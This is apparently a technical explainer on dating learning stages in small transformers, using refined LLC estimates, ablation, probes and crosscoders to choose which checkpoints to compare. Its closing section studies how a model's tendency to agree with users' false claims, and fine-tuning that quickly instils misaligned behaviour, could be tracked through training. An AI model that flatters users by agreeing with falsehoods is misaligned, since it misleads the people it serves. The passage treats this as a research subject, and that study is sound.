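The whole-model curve has a single transition here, from step 8,500 to step 17,000. If we compared only the checkpoints at its two ends, we would find two new induction heads and might conclude that they formed together. We need a checkpoint between the two peaks to see that one head is mature while the other is still developing. Not every model shows this staggering, because two of the four developed only one induction head.

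In the earlier calculation, a single curve with four boundaries had a one in eight chance of a turning point falling near an event by coincidence. With sixteen such curves, at least one would match about 88 per cent of the time. It is therefore important to choose the head before looking at the timing, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared induction heads with a measure of in-context learning.

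### How the choice of data changes the curve

Wang and colleagues also estimated whole-model curves on other texts, and these are data-refined LLCs. Except on code, they looked like the original curve moved up or down. Among the scientific abstracts, estimates were highest for mathematics, followed by computer science, physics and economics. Moving a curve up or down doesn't change where it is flat, so the datasets other than code give the same boundaries, apart from the shifts around the small fall described earlier.

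The curves measured on programming languages had a different shape, with the growth of the induction circuit more prominent because that circuit matters more for predicting code. A dataset is therefore most likely to reveal new boundaries if predicting it relies on the network's abilities in different proportions from the training data, so swapping one collection of prose for another probably won't reveal any.

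The chosen data can also come from another model. Wang and colleagues trained smaller transformers with zero or one attention layers and used their predictions in place of real text. The loss is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the main model's predictions are from the smaller model's. It differs from the usual loss on tokens generated by the smaller model only by a constant, which cancels in the estimator, and it avoids the noise of generating those tokens.

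A transformer without attention can only learn which token tends to follow which, so an estimate that uses its predictions as data measures how much the main model's weights encode about pairs of tokens. This estimate emphasises the first stage of training. Using a one-layer model's predictions instead emphasises the second stage, in which the main model learns short sequences. For individual heads, the estimates on the one-layer model's predictions were close to those on real text early in training, but the two diverged between steps 6,500 and 8,500. This divergence led to the discovery of the multigram circuit.

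### Behaviours that appear on few inputs

Data refinement is most useful for a behaviour that the network shows only on rare inputs, because such a behaviour may have little effect on an estimate over the whole dataset. Suppose a behaviour concerns one token in a thousand and depends on 100 directions in weight space, each with a curvature of 20 on the relevant tokens and 0 on all others. Averaged over the whole dataset, each curvature is only 0.02. At Wang and colleagues' settings, the soft-count formula gives these directions a combined contribution of 0.15, which is far too small to distinguish from the noise. On a dataset of only the relevant tokens, the same directions contribute 37.5.

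The true LLC doesn't have this problem, because making a loss a thousand times flatter doesn't change its exponent. The rare behaviour is invisible only at the coarse scale where the sampler works. In principle we could raise $n\beta$ a thousandfold instead of choosing the data, but as the section on accuracy showed, this greatly amplifies the error from any remaining slope. Choosing the data is usually safer.

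Estimates on chosen data also have a slope problem. Even at the end of training, when the weights are near a minimum of the loss on the training data, the loss on code or on some rare kind of prompt can still have a slope. Cai's formula for a plain slope gives an error of $-4.5\lVert g\rVert^2$ at these settings, where $g$ is the gradient of the chosen loss with respect to the sampled weights. A gradient of length 2 would lower an estimate by 18, which is about the whole estimate for some heads. In one of Wang and colleagues' repeat runs, the plotted code estimates seem to dip below zero, which a true LLC never does, so the problem probably occurs in practice.

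Estimates on chosen data also include everything else the network needs for those inputs. A prompt that triggers an unusual behaviour still has grammar and common phrases, and the estimate rises as the network learns them. We can separate the behaviour from the rest by running the same sampler on similar inputs that do not trigger it. Wang and colleagues do something like this when they plot the percentage difference between each head's estimate on code and on the training data. If only the curve for the triggering inputs has a plateau at some step, that plateau is a better candidate for a boundary in the behaviour itself.

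### Ablation scores and Hessian traces

We can find out what a component does with less compute by ablating it, which means removing its output and measuring how much the loss rises. Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of ablation over training, replacing the output with zeros, its average, or the output for a different text (resampling ablation). They also calculated the Hessian trace of each head, treating the loss as a function of that head's weights alone.

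| | Refined LLC estimate | Ablation score | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-token head 0:5 | distinct | distinct, but less so | distinct in size |
| Head 0:0 | similar to other multigram heads | distinct for much of training | peaks with other multigram heads |
| Induction head 1:6 | distinct | less distinct | resembles multigram heads |
| Induction head 1:7 | distinct | distinct | peaks later than other heads |
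| Computation per head and checkpoint | 800 gradient steps | evaluations only | 50 Hessian–vector products |

The LLC estimate works better for some heads and the ablation score for others. Ablation showed that head 0:0 was unusual early in training, and Wang and colleagues found that it attended to the spaces between words for part of training before becoming an ordinary multigram head. The LLC estimate showed more clearly than ablation that head 1:6 was not a multigram head. The Hessian traces were noisy, which made it hard to tell real turning points from artefacts. On code they were noisier and showed few of the stage boundaries. Wang and colleagues suspect a fault in their procedure, because some earlier runs with less computation gave cleaner results.

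Resampling ablation, the Hessian trace and the LLC estimate ranked the heads in similar order at the end of training. This is reassuring, but it leaves open what the LLC estimate adds to the other two measures. Wang and colleagues describe the estimate as a kind of ablation in which the sampler makes typical changes to a head's weights instead of deleting its output.

At $n\beta = 30$, an estimate of 50 means that the sampler raised the loss by an average of 1.7. Removing a second-layer head's output raised the loss by no more than about 0.3, so the sampler often does more damage than deletion. A pull of $\gamma = 200$ lets an otherwise unconstrained weight move by about 0.07, which is about the typical size of a weight in a model this wide. The altered head probably sends noise to the rest of the network, which is worse than sending nothing. If so, the estimates partly measure how sensitive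 the network is to noise from each head. Resampling ablation, which also sends a misleading signal, should then give a similar ranking.

This doesn't undermine the clustering results, because noise sensitivity can still distinguish types of heads. But a high estimate does not by itself show how much a head has memorised. I would use ablation scores for a first look at many heads, and keep LLC estimates for heads whose role or timing is still unclear.

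### Other samplers and larger models

Wang and colleagues used plain SGLD to estimate their head curves. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested plain SGLD and an RMSProp version in a four-layer model with 32 heads, at four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. Plain SGLD gave inconsistent head curves, while the RMSProp version did not.

The published comparison shows only one head, the second in the third layer. Nobody knows its true LLC, so the estimates can be judged only by their consistency. The comparison is still a good reason to use the preconditioned sampler for single heads. Wang and colleagues used a step size of 0.001, which was among the four that Hitchcock and Hoogland tested, but the best support for Wang and colleagues' curves is that they match head types the team had identified independently.

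Each curve took about 15 minutes on one TPU chip, and training the model took about an hour, so curves for all 32 heads would take about eight times as long as training. Wang and colleagues estimate that the compute required grows in proportion to the number of heads and the compute per training step, but only with the logarithm of the length of the training run, presumably because the checkpoints are spaced logarithmically. For large models, it makes sense to compute curves for only a few heads, chosen using other measurements.

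The largest model in Wang and colleagues' paper is Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million weights. They compared each head's estimate on code with its estimate on general text. In one layer, a single head stood out, and its attention pattern confirmed that it was the model's only previous-token head. In the next layer, the heads formed two groups by the end of training. The group with relatively high estimates on code consisted of induction heads, with one exception. This is a useful check in a model that the researchers did not train themselves. But Ji and colleagues found no pull strength that worked well for Pythia-1B, so the same procedure may not work for models with a billion weights.

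Some newer work replaces the single number per head with a number for each pair of head and token. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) does this for a model with 3 million weights and 16 heads, using a quantity called the susceptibility. It measures how the loss on a particular token varies together with a component's contribution to the total loss while the sampler runs. A negative value means that the component supports the prediction of that token, and a positive value means that the component suppresses it. Each token then has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and tokens with similar values lie close together on a map. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) groups tokens into clusters in the same way. Unlike with a data-refined LLC, we don't have to guess in advance which dataset will separate the heads.

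Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the tokens that most engage the induction circuit, then changed the weight of those tokens in training to influence how the circuit formed. Such an intervention can test whether a kind of data affects how a component develops, which curves from a single training run cannot do.

### When the rest of the network changes

A weight-refined estimate holds the rest of the network fixed at its values for each checkpoint. Those values change during training, so the estimate for a component can change even when the component doesn't. Suppose the loss is $a^2b^2$, where $a$ is the component's only weight and $b$ belongs to another component. If both are zero, changing $a$ has no effect on the loss, and the component's refined LLC is 0. If training moves $b$ to 1, the loss becomes $a^2$ and the refined LLC rises to 1/2, even though $a$ is still zero.

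The same thing could happen in a transformer. When an induction head starts to read the output of a previous-token head, errors in that output begin to matter, and the estimate for the previous-token head may rise even if that head does what it did before. The start or end of a plateau in a head's curve therefore marks a change in how the head and the rest of the network interact. Comparing the head's weights and attention patterns at checkpoints before and after that point would show whether the head itself changed.

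The other limitation is that we have to choose the components in advance, and they may not match how the network's computation is divided. The induction circuit needs heads in two layers, so no single head's curve shows when the circuit is complete. Sampling several heads together, as Wang and colleagues did with 1:6 and 1:7, helps if we already know which heads to combine. Sixteen heads make 120 pairs, and at 800 sampler steps each, estimating every pair at one checkpoint would take 96,000 steps, almost twice as many as training the model took.

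*Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features*, an exploratory study, instead starts from features learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The study applies LLC estimation to models built from the original network and one such feature, to measure how far the computation behind the feature is confined to particular weights. With this method, we would not need to treat each attention head as a unit, but we would still have to choose the feature.

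## Choosing which checkpoints to compare with probes and features

Stage boundaries, whether for a whole network or for single components, narrow a long series of checkpoints to a few worth studying closely. Researchers have used each part of the procedure below, but no published study appears to have combined them by choosing checkpoints at LLC plateaus and then running the same probe on each.

The nearest published design is in Parley's (2026) *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, which uses plateaus in the loss. Parley trained transformers to predict the last token of sentences from an artificial grammar. The grammar builds each sentence as a tree of hidden symbols, and a network predicts better when it can infer more of the tree. Parley calculated the loss a network would reach at each level of knowledge about the tree,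 and the training curves had plateaus at these values.

Parley then took one checkpoint per plateau and probed its layers for the hidden symbols. The early checkpoints relied on the last few tokens and used only the first few layers. In later ones, the middle layers held the most abstract symbols and the second half of the network refined the prediction. The exact position of a checkpoint on its plateau made no qualitative difference. (Parley calls each plateau a stage, whereas here a plateau is the boundary between two stages.)

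### The procedure

1. Estimate the LLC along the checkpoint series and find the boundaries, each with an interval of training steps.
2. Use ablation to find the components that the behaviour depends on, and find the boundaries in their refined LLC curves too.
3. Take one checkpoint from the plateau on each side of the transition of interest, near the middle of the boundary's interval.
4. Add two or three checkpoints inside the transition, evenly spaced in log time.
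5. Add a control pair, which is two checkpoints from a stretch where the LLC estimate hardly changes. They should be about as far apart in log time as the two plateaus.
6. Run the same probe or feature comparison on every pair.

To study how the two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues learned induction, we can compare checkpoints from steps 8,500 and 17,000, where the main transition begins and ends. Checkpoints at about steps 10,100, 12,000 and 14,300 divide the transition evenly on a log scale. The two induction heads peak several thousand steps apart, so at least one of these intermediate checkpoints should fall between the peaks. Step 900 is also worth including because the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to connect around then.

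Steps 25,000 and 50,000 can serve as the control pair. They span a doubling of training time, as the transition does, and the LLC estimate rose by only 1.77 in total after step 17,000. With the control pair, we have eight checkpoints, which form 28 pairs.

The control pair shows how much a probe or feature changes while the LLC estimate is nearly level. We should expect some change, because this network's loss kept falling after step 17,000. If a probe changes as much between the control checkpoints as across the transition, the boundary is not especially informative about the behaviour.

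But one control pair is weak evidence. If the transition had no special effect, the change across it would still be larger than the change across the control pair about half the time. With five training runs, each with its own control pair, it would be larger in all five only about 1 time in 32. Refitting the probe on the same checkpoint with several random seeds also helps, since that measures the noise in the probe itself.

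The search for components in step 2 should cover checkpoints from the middle of training as well as the final one, because a head can perform a function for part of training and then stop. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) makes the same recommendation after studying three models with about a billion weights each. Its screen for the heads behind a capability reached 67 per cent recall after 0.3 to 2 per cent of training.

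The same study shows why step 4 is necessary. It used ten logarithmically spaced checkpoints per model. In Pythia-1B, induction and attention sinks (heads that attend mostly to the start of the text) seemed to emerge together at 6 billion tokens, but according to the study, more closely spaced checkpoints might reveal two separate transitions.

### Why plateaus give the before and after

A checkpoint from the steepest point of the curve, where the network is changing fastest, is a poor choice for either the "before" or the "after" in a comparison. Hoogland and colleagues expect the Bayesian posterior to concentrate stably around one solution at a plateau. In the middle of a transition, the posterior is divided between two solutions.

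*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the posterior during a transition as a mixture of an old and a new phase, each with about half the probability at the peak. A real checkpoint is a single setting of the weights and can't be a mixture, but it can have a half-formed circuit. At step 12,000, for example, one induction head may work while the other is still forming. Comparing this checkpoint with step 8,500 or with the final one would miss a different part of the change in each case.

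Small errors in timing also matter less on a plateau. In the worked example of eight checkpoints, the LLC estimate changes by 1 between steps 800 and 1,600 and by 17 between steps 1,600 and 3,200. Picking a checkpoint twice as late as intended therefore gives nearly the same network on the plateau, at least as measured by the LLC, but a very different one on the slope.

Checkpoints inside the transition can also establish the order of events, such as whether a probe changes before or after a head's attention pattern. Comparing only the two plateaus would not reveal this.

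The whole-model curve can be flat while the curve of a relevant component is steep, for example when changes in two components cancel. In that case, it is better to take the checkpoint from a plateau in the component's curve.

### Making the probe comparable

To compare two checkpoints with a probe, we can fit the probe on one and apply it unchanged to the other, or fit a new probe on each with the same data and settings. The unchanged probe tests whether the network still represents the property in the same direction of its activation space, while the refitted probe tests whether it represents the property in any direction. Running both is worthwhile because if only the refitted probe succeeds, the representation has changed direction.

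We need to check a probe before applying it unchanged to other checkpoints. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of the beliefs of fine-tuned models, fitted truth probes to the original model on 1,600 statements, half of them true, about translations, comparisons of numbers, general facts and cities. The researchers kept a layer's probe only if it ranked a true statement above a false one at least 95 per cent of the time on the training statements. They then confirmed that the probes generalised before applying them to fine-tuned checkpoints.

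Probe accuracy is often a poor measure for comparing checkpoints. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) fitted linear probes for 164 distinctions at checkpoints of one language model. The median accuracy was 0.653 in the untrained network, 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at the end. Accuracy could not rank the 61 checkpoints because nearly all of them were at the ceiling. The probe's margin, which measures how widely it separates the two classes, varied more. Its median rose from 13.8 early on to 16.5 later, then fell to 14.8 at the end. The untrained network's accuracy is also a useful baseline, since it was well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

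A harder probing task can also help us choose checkpoints. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) compared probes over the early training of a language model. When the two classes differed by a single word, probes for moral and sentiment distinctions rose from chance to their maximum accuracy within one 1,000-step interval. Probes for syntax, and for moral distinctions that depend on several words together, improved gradually. Two probes that seem to measure the same property can therefore give different estimates of when the model learned it, so we should choose the probe before looking at the LLC curve.

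The test items must also stay the same at every checkpoint. If an item is suitable for a probe only when the model behaves a certain way on it, the set of suitable items changes as the behaviour develops. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) describes how this mixes a change in the representation with a change in the items. The researchers wanted a fixed panel of at least forty classes with two items each, but no window of neighbouring checkpoints had one. Anyone comparing checkpoints across a jump in ability should expect this problem, because that is when the most items become suitable or unsuitable.

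### The multigram circuit

Among published work that uses the LLC itself, Wang and colleagues' discovery of the multigram circuit comes closest to this procedure, though they used ablation and patching instead of probes. A single attention head can memorise simple multigrams, but more complicated ones, such as nested brackets, may require a combination of heads in both layers.

The two-layer model begins to behave differently from a one-layer model between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Wang and colleagues reasoned that any cooperation between layers should start around then, and that it might displace simpler multigrams the heads had already learned. To test this, they compared each head's LLC estimates on a one-layer model's predictions with its estimates on ordinary text, as described earlier.

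As the two sets of estimates diverged, the estimates on the one-layer model's data began to fall for the first-layer multigram heads, while they rose for second-layer heads. A relative fall was easy to explain for some heads, such as the induction heads, because they had developed other functions by the end of training. The fall for the first-layer multigram heads was surprising because ablation indicated that they mainly predicted multigrams throughout training.

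Wang and colleagues then compared two checkpoints, step 8,500 and step 50,000. At each, they listed the predictions that worsened most when they ablated a head, the same method they had used to sort the heads by function.

| Pattern | Head at step 8,500 | Head at step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "ago" after a period of time, as in "years ago" | 0:0 | 1:0 |
| "than" in comparisons such as "more ... than" | 0:7 | 1:1 |
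| Words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions" | 0:7 | no longer among the top predictions of 0:7 |
| Closing brackets | 1:5 | 1:5, supported by 0:7 |

At step 8,500, head 1:0 did not appear to help predict "ago". By the end of training, head 0:0 predicted "ago" only as the end of a longer word, such as "Santiago" or "archipelago". Head 0:7 stopped specialising in word fragments and came to affect much the same bracket patterns as head 1:5.

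A pattern's absence from these lists doesn't show that a head has lost it completely. Each list holds 1,000 predictions from 100,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, or about one in 100,000, so a head could still contribute a little to "transactions" even if the word isn't on its list.

Wang and colleagues therefore ran two other checks. One was path patching, the test described earlier, which showed that head 1:5 came to depend on the first-layer multigram heads for nested brackets. Patching also hurt performance on non-nested brackets between steps 8,500 and 17,000, but the effect was small by the end of training.

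The other check used composition scores. The scores between multigram heads in the two layers fell between steps 900 and 6,500 and began to rise again after step 8,500, when the scores between first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads began to fall. For each first-layer multigram head, the scores with the second-layer multigram heads rose together, which suggests a shared change rather than unrelated ones.

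Together, the ablations, the patching and the composition scores are good evidence that the two layers came to work together. The timing of the migrations is less clear. Steps 8,500 and 50,000 lie on either side of two transitions, so the lists can't show whether "ago" moved while the induction heads formed or in the long period after step 17,000. A list for step 17,000 would answer this. Another for step 25,000 would supply the control pair and show how many patterns change heads when the LLC estimate is nearly level.

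### Choosing by accuracy and activation similarity

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, chose their checkpoints by looking for shifts in either accuracy or activations, without using the LLC. They tested three language models with about a billion weights each on subject–verb agreement, for example whether the model prefers "the keys are" to "the keys is". They also measured how similar the middle-layer activations were between every pair of checkpoints.

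In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50 per cent at 128 million training tokens to over 90 per cent at 4 billion, then stayed stable until training ended at 286 billion. The researchers chose these three checkpoints and a fourth at 1 billion tokens, where a smaller bend in the curve suggested that the model learned some kinds of agreement earlier than others.

The researchers compared the checkpoints with a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on activations from several checkpoints at once. It describes the activations as combinations of features from one shared list, so researchers can follow a single feature through training. Separate dictionaries would give each checkpoint its own list, and the features in different lists might not correspond.

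To find out when a feature mattered, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much removing it at each checkpoint would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of each effect by the total over the checkpoints. A feature with effects of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 at three checkpoints would have shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Shares do not show the absolute size of an effect, so the researchers looked only at the features with the largest effects.

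The features kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. At 1 billion tokens, important features responded to particular word fragments, such as "-ans". At 4 billion, one responded to plural nouns for people. At 286 billion, features responded to prepositions and to nouns formed from verbs, and the preposition feature had a share of 0.99. Someone looking only at accuracy would have had no reason to compare the last two checkpoints.

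*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) also applied crosscoders to pre-training checkpoints. It found that most features began to form around one point in training and that more complex patterns came later. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) instead trains a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's autoencoder. This keeps the features aligned and shortens the autoencoders' training, but comparing two distant checkpoints then depends on every autoencoder in between.

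Crosscoders take so much compute that the choice of checkpoints matters. Bayazit and colleagues estimate about 6 hours on one A100 GPU for a pair of checkpoints from a model with a billion weights. At that rate, all 19,900 pairs from 200 checkpoints would take more than 13 years, and the 28 pairs from eight checkpoints would take a week. The researchers also warn that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they selected.

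Accuracy and activation similarity are easier to measure than the LLC in models the size of Pythia-1B, where LLC estimation ran into the problems described earlier. But accuracy can only be measured on a known task. Activation similarity doesn't require the right answers, but it changes whenever the activations move, even if the network's computation stays the same.

### Signals from activations without labels

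Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal that needs only the network's hidden states. Yang attaches a small model that tries to sort the hidden states into clusters, without affecting the network's training. All clusters share a learned precision $\beta$, the inverse of their variance. They can separate only when $\beta$ exceeds a critical value,

$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

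where $\lambda_{\max}$ here is the variance of the hidden states in the direction in which they vary most. If that variance is 4, for example, the critical value is 0.25. Below it, the best arrangement puts every cluster at the same point. A ratio $\beta/\beta_c$ above 1 therefore indicates that the hidden states have begun to have usable structure.

In a network that learns modular arithmetic, the ratio was already above 1 by step 100, about 8,400 steps before accuracy on new examples changed. Yang explains that crossing the critical value makes the old arrangement unstable but does not immediately produce the new one, because the separation starts at the scale of random noise and can take very long to become visible. The delay was proportional to weight decay to the power −1.23, so doubling the weight decay shortened it by a factor of about 2.3. None of the three runs without weight decay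 generalised.

We can use a crossing like this as a cue to save checkpoints more often, but not to choose the "after" checkpoint. The critical value also depends only on the direction of greatest variance. A behaviour that affects few inputs would probably not change that value, so the signal is better for detecting broad changes in representation than a particular behaviour.

Yang also trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of a fixed language model and measured how consistently each feature responded to one part of speech. The features in the top tenth after 5 per cent of the autoencoder's training had an average consistency of 0.82 at the end, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 by chance. Yang attributes how a feature turns out partly to random initialisation. If one of two separately trained dictionaries lacks a feature, the cause may therefore be the initialisation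 rather than the language model. Training several crosscoders with different seeds would help to rule this out.

### The influence of training examples over time

Lee and colleagues start from the training data instead of the activations. They run a sampler around each checkpoint, much as in LLC estimation, and measure the influence of one example on another by calculating how their losses vary together. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, giving more weight to one example in training should lower the loss on the other.

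When the posterior is split between an old phase with probability $\pi$ and a new one with probability $1-\pi$, the covariance of the two losses gains an extra term,

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j,$$

where $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the differences in average loss between the phases for the two examples. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 when the phases are equally likely and 0.0475 when one has 95 per cent of the probability. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, and most strongly for the examples on which the phases disagree most.

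Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learns facts about animals and plants. It first learns to tell animals from plants, and later mammals from birds. The example "dog" at first helped the network learn "sparrow", because both are animals, and later hindered it, because only one is a mammal. Influence peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction. Removing an example for only a short part of training affected the loss most when it was removed during its peak in influence.

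They also found that influence changes suddenly in language models, for tokens such as delimiters and repeated sequences, at the times of known transitions. Influence is good for finding which data drove a change, because retraining without those data at the right time can test the result causally. It is less useful as independent confirmation of an LLC boundary, because both measurements use the same kind of sampler around the same checkpoint, and poor sampler settings could distort both.

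### When the LLC and the probe disagree

| LLC estimate | Probe or features | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Change more than in the control pair | One reorganisation affected both, or two changes happened to coincide | Ablate or patch the component; repeat in other training runs |
| Changes | Do not change | The transition concerns another behaviour; the probe is at its ceiling; the loss became steeper | Use the margin or a harder probe; refine the LLC to the behaviour's data; vary $n\beta$ |
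| Flat | Change | The behaviour is rare; changes in two components cancel; the test items changed | Estimate the LLC of single components on relevant inputs; fix the items |
| Changes at one time | Change at another | The parts form before they work together; the events are separate | Add checkpoints between the two times; patch at each |

If the LLC estimate changes between checkpoints but the probe's accuracy doesn't, the probe is the first thing to check, since a probe with an accuracy of 0.998 has almost no room to improve. If its margin doesn't change either, the transition probably involves something else, and the behaviour may not have changed. This can be a useful result, but it is evidence only about the property the probe detects, which the network may not use.

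Probes or features often enough change while the LLC curve is flat that we shouldn't skip checkpoints just because the curve is flat. The features of Pythia-1B kept changing long after accuracy levelled off, and "ago" may have moved between heads while the language model's LLC estimate was nearly flat. If the refined LLC of the relevant heads is also flat, we should trust the probe, provided its change is clearly larger than in the control pair.

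Differences in timing are harder to interpret because some delay is normal. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) studied a transformer trained on data with several levels of hidden structure, where the loss shows which level the network has learned. Each level was also detectable in the correlations between activations at different positions, but only one stage after the loss showed that the network had learned it. Using the activations to date the learning would therefore have placed it one stage too late.

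Before interpreting a delay between a stage boundary and a jump in a probe's results, we should compare it with the uncertainty in when each occurred. Suppose the boundary lies between steps 8,000 and 8,500, and the probe's results jump between checkpoints at steps 8,400 and 9,000. The two events could be simultaneous, or up to 1,000 steps apart. Saving more checkpoints around the jump would narrow this range, but the 500-step uncertainty in the boundary would remain.

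### Following a disposition through a jump in ability

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. An ordinary test can show that a model has the same disposition before and after it becomes much more capable, but the causes may have changed. This matters for safety because, according to *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an essay on LLC estimation, most of the risk comes from sudden, undesired changes to a model's values or capabilities during training or use.

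Suppose a model agrees with false claims 60 per cent of the time at both the plateau before a jump in ability and the plateau after it. At each checkpoint, we fit a truth probe to ordinary statements and apply it to users' claims. The probe ranks a true claim above a false one 55 per cent of the time before the jump and 92 per cent after it. For a control pair of checkpoints from a later quiet stretch of training, the figures are 91 and 92 per cent.

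The two models behave the same way, but probably for different reasons. The earlier model may agree with a false claim because it can't tell that the claim is false, whereas the later model agrees even though its activations distinguish true claims from false ones. To find out whether the later model uses that information, we would remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the rate of agreement changes. More factual training could help correct the earlier model but might do little for the later one.

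Refined LLC estimates could help us choose the plateaus in this example. We would estimate the LLC of the relevant heads on prompts with false claims and on matched prompts with true ones, then look for boundaries that appear only on the false claims. The ordinary loss doesn't suit this case well because a disposition has no correct next token. The modified loss of Ji and colleagues, which uses the checkpoint's own predictions as the reference, would avoid both this problem and the slope problem.

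Some dispositions come from fine-tuning, where the change may be quick. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites work by Turner and colleagues, who fine-tuned models by training only a very small number of added weights. The models learned directions associated with misaligned behaviour within a narrow window of training steps. Checkpoints saved only at the start and end of fine-tuning would miss this window.

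The added weights are a natural component for a refined LLC, since they are few and contain everything fine-tuning changed. This LLC is hard to estimate with the ordinary loss at the start of fine-tuning, because the original model is not at a minimum for the new data. We can instead find the window with a behavioural test, restart fine-tuning just before it with the same data order, and save a checkpoint every few steps.
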